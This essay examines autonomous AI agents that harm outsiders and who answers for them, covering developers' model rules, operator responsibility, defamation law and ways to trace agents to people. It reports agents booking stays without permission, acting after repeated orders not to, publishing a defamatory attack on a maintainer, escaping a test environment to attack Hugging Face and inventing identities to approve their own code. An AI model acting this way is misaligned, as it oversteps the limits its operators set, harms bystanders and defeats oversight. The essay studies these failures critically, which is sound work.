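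The same problem has appeared in a consumer product. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and Paul reported for Reuters that it was modelled on OpenClaw. In November Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. In one post, relayed in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, an employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable stay without permission. Muse reminded another employee to answer a private message in an app she had never knowingly connected. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

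Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many of the strangest messages were fabricated by the model, not leaked. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report faults, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The reminder is the most instructive example because Muse did have some kind of permission, and permissions, like instructions, can be interpreted in ways that the person who gave them never considered. A person who lets a program see her notifications may expect it to mention a delivery, but the same permission can also let it read a letter from her sister.

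An agent may also act on its own after its owner has told it not to. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports such a claim about xAI's Grok Bot from NewCore, a company that sells security for agents. NewCore says an owner told the bot four times not to act on its own, and that the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore has an interest in such stories, but xAI did later add a switch that turns off the bot's unprompted messages. A switch is better than an instruction because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets it.

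### What developers tell their models about outsiders

The companies that train models have also written down how they want their models to fill the gaps. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it says both expresses and shapes who Claude is. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. Both companies use these texts to guide how their models behave, but neither text can block a post. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

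Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should follow instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, operators and users. An operator in this sense is a company or individual that builds on Anthropic's models, and a user is whoever talks to what the operator builds. Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent for themselves is both. Everyone else is a non-principal, including maintainers, Wikipedia editors and AIR-L subscribers. Claude should care about their interests but not take orders from them.

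Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Under a stricter rule, Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. A maintainer who asks an agent the same question is not a user, so that rule does not cover them, but the general duty of honesty should still exclude a false answer. Most communities would want an agent to say what it is before anybody asks, though it is less clear that the general duty requires this.

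Anthropic wants Claude to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This suggests that an agent that finds a fault in somebody else's open-source library while working on its operator's program should tell the operator and leave the pull request to them. But an operator who says "find bugs in scientific projects and fix them" has asked for pull requests, so an agent that only reported the bugs to the operator would not be doing what they want.

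The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in what it calls the chain of command, and the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal. In explaining its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says that an agent with incomplete instructions is expected to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

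Both companies expect the model to fill the gaps, but they differ in how they account for outsiders. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh outsiders' interests, though it doesn't say how much weight to give them. The other company's term, "side effects", fits an unwanted pull request less well, because the evening a maintainer spends reviewing it is part of what the operator asked for. On a narrow reading, a model that avoided deleting files and leaking passwords could submit fifty mediocre patches and still have controlled its side effects.

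Both companies also have to decide how often an agent should ask its operator. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but considers it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. In Meta's Muse, a separate component called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small action will start approving without thinking. They are probably right, because requests for approval protect third parties only if they are rare enough for the operator to read them.

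### If a project says no

Suppose an agent's operator has told it to fix bugs in scientific software, and a maintainer closes its pull request with a comment that the issue is for human newcomers. Under Anthropic's rules, the maintainer is not a principal, so the comment is not an order. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents, emails and search results as information, not commands. This is a sensible defence against strangers who try to take over an agent by writing instructions where it will read them. If OpenAI's long-running model had followed such a rule, it would have posted to Slack instead of following the contest's instructions.

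The same rule weakens some of the defences that communities have built. The notice in which llama.cpp's developers tell agents to stop and leave the project alone is an instruction in a document, and so was the hidden sentence that ICML used to catch reviewers. A model that treated all such text only as information would not be bound by the notice and would not follow the hidden sentence. It would still have to consider the notice as evidence that the project's owners don't want it there. An agent that cares about their interests should leave for that reason, unless it thinks its operator's wishes matter more, a judgment the constitution leaves to the model.

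The operator would probably also want the agent to leave, since people who want to help scientific projects generally want to help projects that want the help. The agent could thank the maintainer, tell its operator why the request failed, and look for another bug. If the reason was unclear, it could ask one polite question. OpenAI's emphasis on staying within bounds and keeping users informed also supports leaving, because the task ends when the request is closed, and campaigning against that decision would be a new task.

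An attack on the maintainer would break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Anthropic does not want Claude to help anybody make defamatory claims about real people, so Claude should not write a post with invented details about a volunteer, even if the operator orders it. A persona would not change this, because whoever sets up the agent may give Claude a character only within Anthropic's policies. Under OpenAI's approach, a request to fix bugs does not cover an effect on the world as serious as a personal attack on a stranger. Nobody knows which company's model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, so it is unclear whose rules it broke.

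Milder responses are harder to judge. MJ Rathbun's operator had asked the agent to blog about its activity on GitHub. It could have satisfied both the operator and the rules with a short, accurate post saying that matplotlib had closed its pull request because the issue was reserved for people. TomWikiAssist, which ran on one of Anthropic's models, complained about editors' conduct but didn't invent a scandal about anyone. Still, a considerate agent would probably have noticed that the editors wanted to talk to Jacobs and gone to get him.

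That only works if the operator answers. Both companies assume that a person reads the agent's reports and decides what to do next, but an operator who replies "you respond, dont ask me" has returned that decision to the agent. The rules can prevent the agent's worst behavior, but the agent can't learn from them what the operator would have wanted. An operator who doesn't want to be asked could at least use the kind of instruction that worked best in the die-roll experiments, a specific ban in their own words, such as "If a project closes your pull request, do not reply, do not write about the people involved, and tell me." Using OpenClaw's approval setting would be safer still.

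## Is the operator responsible? The moral argument and the law

An operator who leaves OpenClaw's approval setting off may not read a post until days after others have. If the post harms someone, the operator can say, "I didn't tell it to do that, and I had no idea it would," an excuse people often accept from one another. Whether the excuse is good enough depends partly on a moral question, which is what people must control or foresee before others can fairly blame them. It is also a legal question, and the law sometimes makes people pay for harm even when they are not to blame.

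### The excuse at its best

Suppose an agent that repairs scientific software publishes a blog post falsely accusing a maintainer, Lena, of faking her test results. The agent's operator never saw the post.

Besides saying "I didn't know", the operator can point out that they gave the agent a useful goal and had some reason to expect restraint, since companies train language models not to defame people. Many other people were running similar agents with similar settings, apparently without anything like this happening. If the operator took only the risks that these others also took, it seems unfair to blame only the person whose agent happened to target Lena.

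In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias turned this kind of excuse into a general argument about machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. The operator of a machine that adapts as it works cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, and often cannot watch it or step in.
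4. The operator therefore lacks enough control over some of the machine's acts.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold the operator responsible for those acts.

By the same reasoning, the manufacturer and the programmer are not responsible, because they cannot predict the act either. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody could have predicted the delay. When nobody can be held responsible, Matthias says there is a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

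An OpenClaw agent fits much of this description. The model does not learn while it runs, but the agent rewrites its memory and persona files, so its behaviour can change with what it reads. Matthias also notes that agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", and that the creator may not discover a fault until much later. The same is true of an operator who reads their agent's blog only when they feel like it.

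The third step fits less well. Matthias's examples of machines that nobody can supervise include a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, and a controller that runs sixteen lifts too fast for a person to follow. He considers having an expert check every diagnosis, but replies that a clinic with an expert would not need the program. But a blog post can wait until the operator has time to read it, and anyone able to run an agent can read a blog post. Matthias also assumes that people can't do without these machines. That may be true of cancer diagnosis in poor regions, but open-source projects can manage without unattended pull requests. The agent that accused Lena ran unsupervised mainly because its operator found that convenient.

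A more general weakness of the first two steps is that they don't specify what the operator has to control. Although the operator did not choose the words about Lena, they chose to let a program publish without review, knowing that they could not predict what it would publish. Matthias anticipates something like this objection. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But people are often responsible for statistical risks. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, is to blame for hitting a child who steps out, even though the driver could not have known which child it would be.

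### Careless set-up and earlier choices

The most familiar reply to the excuse is that the operator was negligent. Operators who set up or supervise an agent carelessly are at fault for that, even if nobody could have predicted the particular post. They only had to foresee that an unsupervised agent might publish something false about somebody, and by 2026 it was common knowledge that language models invent facts. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog compared MJ Rathbun's operator to a person who pulls a trigger without looking. Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun "where the monkey could find it", which also describes carelessness but attributes more of the decision to the agent.

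How much care is enough? The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947. A precaution is due when its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an agent publishes 100 posts a month and each takes two minutes to read. Reading them all takes the operator three hours and twenty minutes. If one post in 100 defames somebody, who then spends 20 hours dealing with it, the expected harm is 20 hours a month and the operator should read everything. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected harm is only two hours, and reading everything takes more time than it saves. But if only ten of the posts mention a real person, the operator can read those ten in 20 minutes, which is worth doing at either rate. This comparison treats an hour of the operator's time as equal to an hour of the victim's, which is generous to the operator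 because the victim never agreed to the risk.

A negligent operator is responsible for being careless. Another reply is that the operator is responsible for the attack itself, because it can be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have very little control at the moment of a crash, but we hold them responsible for the crash as well as for the drinking, because they chose to drink and then drive. Likewise, an operator who writes a persona file telling an agent never to back down may be responsible for what it does to a maintainer while the operator is asleep. The earlier choice can also be a vague instruction, as when people in the die-roll experiments turned the dial towards profit.

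This reply holds only if the operator's choice is really connected to the harm. Shambaugh considers one version of events in which the operator wrote the combative persona file largely as published, which would make the attack "predictable (even if unintended)". In another version, the agent added the combative lines itself. The operator's earlier choice would then have been to let the file change without looking at it, which is careless but much further from choosing a fight.

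### Answering without blame

An operator can also owe Lena an answer without being to blame. Matthias notes that "responsible" may mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, but he requires control for this as well as for blame. Ordinary life suggests that people can owe an answer even for what they couldn't control. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no differently about it from a bystander. Most people in his place would want to speak to the parents.

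Lena's case is far less grave, but the operator is more than a bystander. They started the agent, get whatever benefit it brings, and can read its session transcripts and switch it off. It seems fair to expect them to take the post down, tell Lena how it came about, and keep the agent off until they understand what went wrong.

A duty can fall on people regardless of fault without implying blame. If a glass slips from your wet hand at dinner, I wouldn't accuse you of negligence, but you would still offer to sweep it up.

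This reply is limited, since an explanation doesn't repair Lena's reputation or settle who should pay if she loses work because of the post.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks that whoever releases an agent should be accountable for the harm it causes. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. "It's your dog." He was criticising companies that deploy agents and then avoid responsibility, but the comparison works for individuals too. It doesn't settle when an operator should be liable, though, because the law on dog bites varies. In California an owner is generally liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone. Some other American states keep an older rule, under which the victim has to show that the owner knew or should have known the dog was dangerous. Applied to agents, the California rule would make an operator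 liable for an agent's first false accusation, while under the older rule the operator might be liable only for later ones.

A dog's breeder also has little influence over the dog once it is sold, whereas the company behind a model can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) against blaming the nearest human for failures of a whole system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who were used to relying on it, mishandled the plane.

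Her warning applies to an operator who trusted a program's default settings, or who has to approve 200 actions a day and misses a bad one. It applies less to someone who runs an agent as a hobby, since nobody assigned them the job and they can stop at any time. In either case, the warning is a reason to look for others who share the blame, but the operator still has a duty to take the post down.

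### Four operators

The replies give different results depending on what the operator did. Imagine four people whose agents all publish the false accusation about Lena.

Priya reads every post before approving it, but she approved this one without checking the claim. Daniel wrote a persona file that tells his agent to expose anyone who treats it unfairly, and he never looks at its blog. Ruth gave her agent a neutral persona, forbade it to write about people, limited it to three projects and read its blog every evening. She found the post the same day, deleted it, apologised to Lena and shut the agent down. Omar took the same precautions, but when Lena complained he left the post up and the agent running for another week, and it published a second accusation.

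| Operator | Matthias's argument | Negligence | Tracing to an earlier choice | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Responsible, because she could have stopped the post | At fault if a reasonable check would have exposed the error | Unnecessary, because she made the final decision | Must explain why she approved it |
| Daniel | Excused | At fault for the persona file and for not looking | Responsible for the attack itself | Must explain and correct it |
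| Ruth | Excused | Not at fault | Not responsible | Has explained and corrected it |
| Omar | Excused until the complaint, responsible afterwards | At fault from the complaint onwards | Responsible for the second accusation | Has failed to do either |

Matthias's argument gives its worst answer in Daniel's case, because the less he checks what his agent writes, the better his excuse. He even has a better excuse than Priya, who read what her agent wrote. A community that accepted this would reward operators for not checking. Matthias could reply that Daniel controlled the persona file and is responsible for that. This reply is sensible, but it concedes that people can be responsible for an unpredictable act through a choice they made earlier.

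How responsible Priya is depends on how many posts she has to approve. If there are two a day, she should have asked how the agent knew that Lena had faked anything. If there are 200, her approval is close to a formality, and Elish's warning applies to any employer who made her the safeguard. If Priya had set up that arrangement herself, the carelessness would be hers.

Ruth is the hardest case, and here it seems right to accept part of Matthias's conclusion. She did nothing that deserves blame, yet Lena has lost an evening and perhaps some of her reputation. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. That works when a space agency loses a vehicle on Mars, but no fund compensates maintainers, so if Ruth owes nothing, Lena bears the whole loss herself. A rule that made Ruth pay regardless of fault would at least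 shift the loss to the person who chose to take the risk. But it might discourage careful people from running agents at all, while doing little about careless ones who hide their names.

None of the views excuses Omar in the second week. Once he has read Lena's complaint, he knows the relevant facts and can stop the agent with one command, so he meets Matthias's own conditions for responsibility. MJ Rathbun's operator was in much the same position during the six days they kept the agent running despite knowing of the bad reactions, regardless of who wrote the persona file.

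### Software as an instrument

In American law, "agent" has an older meaning: a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises agency law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which isn't itself law but which courts often follow. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way its user did not expect, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty tool.

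An employer is usually liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If Ruth had hired a student to write her blog and the student had libelled Lena, Ruth might well be liable. The rule doesn't directly cover a program, so, oddly, Lena would generally have to show that Ruth herself did something wrong. On the other hand, an employer can sometimes avoid liability by proving that the employee was acting for their own purposes, a defence that makes little sense for a tool.

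Contract law deals with unattended software more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract is also not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person being bound. An operator whose agent books a non-refundable room therefore cannot escape the contract merely because they never saw the booking.

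These statutes matter to online communities when an agent accepts a contributor agreement or confirms that it has the right to submit code. Doing so may bind the operator, although the E-Sign Act's proviso leaves room to dispute whether the agent's click counts as the operator's. The statutes cover business and official transactions, so they don't help someone an agent has insulted.

The best-known ruling on what a program told a stranger is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air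 Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is often attributed to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

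The ruling is less useful against an individual operator than its fame suggests. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. Rivers also based the airline's liability on its failure to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, rather than holding it automatically liable. He found that the airline owed Moffatt that care because it was selling Moffatt a service, but Lena bought nothing from the person whose agent accused her. She could still use Rivers's reasoning against an operator who claimed that the agent was a separate person.

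### What a defendant in California may not argue

California has ruled out that claim by statute. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its text, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Used" is broad enough to include somebody running OpenClaw at home.

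The same section lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, about foreseeability, or that someone else was partly at fault. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences remain.

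AB 316 therefore stops operators from arguing that the agent did it by itself, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm. Ruth could honestly make that argument, and Daniel could try, though he would have to explain his persona file. The statute doesn't make anyone newly liable, because Lena would still have to prove her case under ordinary rules, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden defence, so the statute will probably change few results, though it may save plaintiffs some time and discourage operators from relying on the excuse.

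### Defamation by a post the operator never read

Defamation is the most obvious legal claim for someone in Lena's position. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a guide from the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, cites the attack on Shambaugh as an example of how an agent may expose the people responsible for it to legal risk. The agent is not a legal person, so suing it would be pointless.

In American law, Lena would have to prove that the post contained a false statement of fact that damaged her reputation, that the operator published it to someone else, and that the operator was sufficiently at fault. The accusation that she faked her tests is a statement of fact. Much of what MJ Rathbun wrote about Shambaugh, such as the claim that he was insecure, is closer to opinion, which the law protects. The invented personal details would be better grounds for a suit if they were damaging.

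In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches one person other than its target. Under the general American rule, the defendant can publish a statement through negligence, without intending to. An operator who gives an agent a public blog and reviews none of its posts might therefore publish a libel without having read it.

Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot's statement may struggle to show that anyone else saw it. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how one activist tried to show this. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had falsely accused him of serious crimes, and that its own output said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a program he accused of constant falsehood. In July, Judge Meghan Adams of the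 Delaware Superior Court let the case go ahead, because at that stage she only had to ask whether the allegation was possible. A chatbot's figure about its own past is weak evidence, and Starbuck may have trouble proving it. Lena would not have this difficulty, because the post about her was on a public blog.

*Fault.* A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The US Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth. An operator who never read the post had no doubts about it, so Daniel's habit of not reading his agent's posts would help him if Lena were a public figure. But Lena, as a volunteer who maintains a library, is probably a private person, and the Supreme Court held in Hutchinson v. Proxmire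 (1979) that defendants cannot make someone a public figure through the defamation itself.

Negligence can also be hard to prove. Walters v. OpenAI concerned a false claim by ChatGPT that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because an expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. A person who installed an agent and accepted the defaults could not cite similar efforts of their own, but they might argue that they had relied on the developer's.

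The Georgia court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and held that readers would not have taken the statement as fact. An operator might likewise put a notice on the blog that an AI writes it. The Delaware judge declined to decide how much weight to give Google's warnings before she had seen evidence of who received them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) relays a report that a less receptive Munich court barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI search summaries had made about two publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and did not accept that readers' ability to check the sources excused them. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded The Volokh Conspiracy, comparing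 AI output with rumour, which people know to be unreliable but which can still be "quite damaging". His comparison is a good argument against relying on the operator's notice, because someone deciding whether to hire Lena may remember the accusation and forget who made it.

*After a complaint.* Volokh told the Columbia Journalism Review that an AI company that learned its program was producing a specific libel and did nothing would be acting with reckless disregard for the truth. The same reasoning would count heavily against Omar, who had Lena's complaint when he let the agent continue. An older American rule might also apply, under which someone who knows of a defamatory message on property they control, such as the wall of a bar, and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable for its continued publication. It is less certain that courts would apply this rule to a blog.

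By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine suits in American courts over libellous AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Georgia, Delaware and Munich cases all concern a company's own AI service. They leave open how much supervision a court would expect of a hobbyist, and whether writing a persona file makes the operator an author of what the agent writes.

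They also leave open how Section 230 would apply. This American statute prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. An operator might invoke it by claiming that the words about Lena came from the model's developer. Volokh argues that the statute does not protect AI companies, because it excludes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. An operator who chose the agent's goal, wrote its persona and told it to blog would probably be excluded too.

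### Other people with a share

Operators are among the people whose choices lead to a post like this. They set the agent's goal, persona and permissions, and they decide whether to read anything it writes. They are also usually the first people who can stop the agent once somebody complains.

The model's developer decides how the model responds when a persona file encourages it to be combative. The developer has a strong reason to improve the model's training, because one improvement could prevent the same attack by thousands of agents. Volokh thinks AI companies may be liable for negligence if a flaw in a product's design causes it to generate libels, particularly against private people who can prove a loss. Shambaugh could not easily bring such a claim, because the operator of the agent that attacked him had switched between several companies' models.

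In California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, the developer was also the operator. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but the state argues that a company that knows its models are unpredictable should take more care.

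In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the case when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described it in mid-November. Even if the state wins, the result may not apply to individuals. OpenAI had years of test results to go on, while a hobbyist has a persona file and perhaps some news reports. The state's claims of unfair business practices and public nuisance also fit a company that endangers many people better than a person whose agent insults someone.

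Developers of agent software choose its defaults, such as OpenClaw's full access without prompts. If their software can publish to the world, they should expect many users to keep those defaults. Giving the software away doesn't change that, though it may make it unfair to demand compensation from volunteers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, similarly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It otherwise treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defects without proof of negligence. The directive would do little for Lena anyway, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not a damaged reputation by itself. If a commercial agent deleted a stranger's family photos, the stranger might be able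 to claim from its manufacturer. A person who merely runs the agent is not its manufacturer, so any claim against them would have to rely on other law.

One party's share of the responsibility does not reduce another's. Even if the developer trained the model badly, Daniel still wrote the persona file, and Omar still has to take the post down. A court can, however, divide damages between several defendants, and AB 316 leaves California's courts free to consider the fault of others.

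The platform that hosts the blog has the weakest connection to what the agent writes. It could hardly check every post beforehand, and in the United States Section 230 generally protects it because the words are not its own. After a complaint, its position is a little like Omar's, since it can remove the post or suspend the account. It may also be the only one of these parties the victim can reach. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent, but he knew its account was on GitHub.

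## Tracing an agent to a person

GitHub could have suspended the account behind the attack on Shambaugh, but he would still have had nobody to question. A rule that the operator answers for the agent can't be enforced if nobody can find the operator, and someone who runs an agent at home, under accounts made for it, can be very hard to find.

### What a maintainer can see

Anyone can download OpenClaw and start it, so no company has a list of the people who run it. Several companies may have clues, though. GitHub has an email address for the account and can see the network address it connects from. If the agent runs on a rented server, the server company knows who pays for it, and the model company knows who pays for the model. A maintainer sees only a username and would usually need a court order to learn more, because these companies have good reasons not to give a customer's details to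 a stranger. A careful operator leaves fewer clues. The anonymous matplotlib operator spread the agent's work over several companies' models, and someone who runs a model on their own hardware doesn't need a model company.

A ban is only a small setback for such an operator, who can connect the agent's memory and persona files to a new account and carry on with the same character. Accounts are also for sale. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between 4.8 and 128.1 million US dollars a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to show how big the trade is, but even the low figure suggests that a banned operator could easily buy a replacement.

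### Machine accounts and labels

The version of GitHub's terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026 doesn't allow bots to register accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account", which only performs automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions", even if several people direct it. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to one free personal account.

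GitHub, then, holds the owner responsible for what the agent does, but all it learns about the owner is that somebody has a working email address. A real name is optional on a free account, and the account rules don't require a machine account to show who owns it. Wikipedia's bot policy does require a bot's page to identify its operator's own account. GitHub's limit of one machine account per person is also hard to enforce, since GitHub would have to notice that two email addresses belong to the same person. Honest operators can comply with almost no effort, but maintainers do most of the work of spotting undeclared agents.

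About half of open-source projects' AI policies require contributors to disclose AI use. But a label such as "Assisted-by" names a tool, and a maintainer with a question needs a person. A missing label is even less informative, because contributors may use AI without labelling it. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 23,237 pull requests from 48 projects and found public signs of AI involvement in 8.4 per cent of them, but in 68.8 per cent of those from the database project ClickHouse. ClickHouse's contributors may use AI more than others do, or they may leave the labels on more often. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum. Labelling puts honest contributors at a disadvantage, since they may have a good patch rejected for disclosing AI use, as de Icaza did with Godot.

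### Vouching for newcomers

In early February 2026, days before the attack on Shambaugh, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) announced Vouch, a system that lets a project turn away strangers until someone it trusts has vouched for them. According to *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), a project keeps a text file of usernames. A trusted member adds a name by writing "vouch" in a comment, or blocks one by writing "denounce". When somebody opens a pull request, a program looks up their username and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for them. Hashimoto wrote in the announcement, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and each project decides who may vouch and what the consequences are.

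A vouch proves that somebody in the project was willing to let the account in, but not that a person is typing, because a vouched member can later hand the account to an agent. The automatic check also exempts bots, though presumably only accounts that GitHub itself marks as bots, so an agent with an ordinary username would still need a vouch.

Vouch makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned operator's new account can't contribute until somebody vouches for it. But it also keeps out capable newcomers who know nobody in the community, and members have to decide whether to vouch for people whose work they may never have seen.

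Projects can also read one another's lists, so a good record in one project can help a contributor in the next, and an unfair denunciation can hurt them there. In *Show HN*, a developer called rosslazer describes an index that collects these lists from across GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The developer plans to let Vouch use the scores to approve contributors automatically. That would save maintainers time, but it would also give people a reason to fake vouches. *Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, describes an agent that invented identities to support its own code, so several approving accounts may not belong to several people.

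### A signed permission for the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would show who sent an agent and what it may do. The credentials are digitally signed pieces of data, called tokens, and build on OpenID Connect, a system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another company, such as Google.

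1. The operator signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token with information about the operator.

2. The operator registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains an identifier and can also describe its abilities and limits.

3. The operator signs a delegation token. It refers to both of the other tokens and lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

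4. The agent presents the tokens to a website, which checks that they are genuine and that the permission covers the request.

If the delegation token only lets an agent open pull requests in three projects, a website could automatically reject a comment from that agent. It couldn't automatically enforce "be considerate to maintainers", because somebody would have to interpret it. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing the limits on specific resources, such as files and websites, and treating instructions in ordinary language as guidance. The professor whose ChatGPT emailed other researchers for data could have used such a limit to let it read the mailbox but not send anything.

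A valid token proves that the operator authorised the agent to do a certain kind of thing, but not that the operator saw a particular post or would have wanted it. Some payment systems come closer to proving approval of a specific action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. An open-source project could similarly ask the operator to sign the exact text of each pull request. The operator might still sign without reading, but could no longer claim that the agent had acted without approval.

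These credentials work best for operators who want people to trust their agents. An operator who wants to hide won't apply for one. A forum could refuse every agent that has no credential, but the agent could sign in pretending to be a person. The forum's rule also wouldn't apply to a blog that the agent runs itself.

Willing operators might also have to authorise the agent separately at each service, and the identity provider could track where it goes. Using a different pseudonym at each service would reduce the tracking, though South and colleagues warn that it would make the system more complicated.

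### Proving that there is a person

To stop agents from posing as people, a forum needs a way for people to prove that they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2025) proposes a credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once. The issuer might be a government that already assigns everyone a tax number. According to the paper, some existing systems use iris scans instead.

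Suppose Nora joins a forum that allows one account per credential. Her phone proves to the forum that she has a valid credential and hasn't used it there before, without revealing which credential it is. The forum knows her only by a pseudonym, which it can't connect to her accounts elsewhere, and the issuer never learns that she joined. If the forum bans her, she can't use the same credential to open another account, so the forum can enforce the ban without knowing who she is. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who can take part. Nora might then be able to open a few more accounts, but not a thousand.

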